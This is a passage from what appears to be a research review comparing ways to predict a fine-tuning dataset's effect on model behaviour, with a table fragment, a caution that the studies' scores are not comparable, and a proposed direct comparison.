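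| GPT-5.6 Sol choosing from eight effects (Ye and colleagues) | The training data | One model call | Which behaviour the data were built to cause | 57% correct, 12.5% by chance |
| First-step gradient (Nadaf) | Weights, 64 training examples and pairs of answers | One gradient per example and answer pair | Change in margin for each prompt | Correlation 0.77 to 0.80 |

The scores in the last column are not comparable between studies. Nadaf's correlation is higher than any of Hunter and colleagues', but it is for margins between fixed answers, and much of it reflects prompts whose margins move easily under any training. Hunter and colleagues' figures are for judged behaviour and compare different training targets. Averaging over groups raises the figure for activation distance, and the AUROC of 0.80 is not a correlation.

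A direct comparison should be feasible. Ye and colleagues' datasets have about 150 examples each and were found on a model with 1.7 billion weights, so a researcher could compute a linear forecast of the whole run for hundreds of datasets and score it on the same questions as the language models.
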